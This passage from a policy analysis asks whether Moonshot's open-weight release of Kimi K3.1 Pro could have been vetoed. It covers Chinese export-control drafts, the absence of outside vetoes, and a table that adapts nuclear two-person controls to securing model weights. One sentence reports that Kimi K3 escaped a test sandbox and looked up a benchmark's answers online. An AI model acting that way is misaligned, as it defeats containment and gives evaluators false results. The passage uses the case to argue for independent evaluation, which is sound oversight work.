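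Moonshot's leaders could have refused to publish the model, but it is less clear whether the Chinese government could have refused in practice. On 16 October, a week before the model went online, China's commerce ministry (商务部 (2026)) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of these technologies.

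The draft's criteria include a size of more than 2 trillion parameters, so K3.1 Pro is large enough to qualify. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports this, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained open-source rights, but the quoted statement does not mention Moonshot.

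Even a registered developer might face little scrutiny. The commerce ministry said open-source AI would qualify for automatic licensing, so companies could in effect export as soon as they filed, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This gives the state advance notice more than a veto. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-sourcing, which is sensible because an export licence can't make it private again.

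The government may still make the check stricter. The same draft would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which could affect models like Kimi. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (August 2026) argued that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Outside China, nobody had an effective veto. Hugging Face could have declined to host the files, but Moonshot could have distributed them some other way. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, but US limits on chips do not stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained. OpenAI's framework and DeepSeek's policy each apply only to that company's own models. As Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025, one company can publish, after very little evaluation, a model that another would consider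 too dangerous.

A second key-holder at Moonshot might have made no difference either, because someone who saw only the company's hacking test would have had the same reasons to approve as everyone else. An outside evaluator with separate tests would have been more useful, particularly since Kimi K3 had escaped a test sandbox in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The evaluator could have started during the twelve days when the model was available only as a service. But tests of a hosted model do not show what people can do after they retrain it, so the evaluator would also have needed the weights before they were published.

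### Features that survive, and their conditions

An AI developer can borrow several parts of the nuclear practice, but each works only under certain conditions.

| Nuclear practice | Use for AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must be present for work on a weapon | Two people approve any copying or movement of unpublished weights | No route to the weights avoids the approval, and the second person can recognize a bad request |
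| The crew does not hold the unlock code | Someone outside the team that wants the release must approve it | The team cannot supply the approval itself, as Minuteman crews in effect could before 1977 |
| Votes come from separate launch centres | Approvers draw on at least two evaluations | The evaluators use different methods and can test the model directly |
| Control comes before launch | Open weights need their own, stricter approval | The company is willing to miss its release date, and evaluators can test the model without its filters |
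| The military screens people with access | Developers screen staff who can reach the weights or approve a release | Colleagues report problems, including those of senior people |
| Rivals share protective locks | Developers share ways of securing weights | The method protects a rival's model without limiting how the rival may use it |
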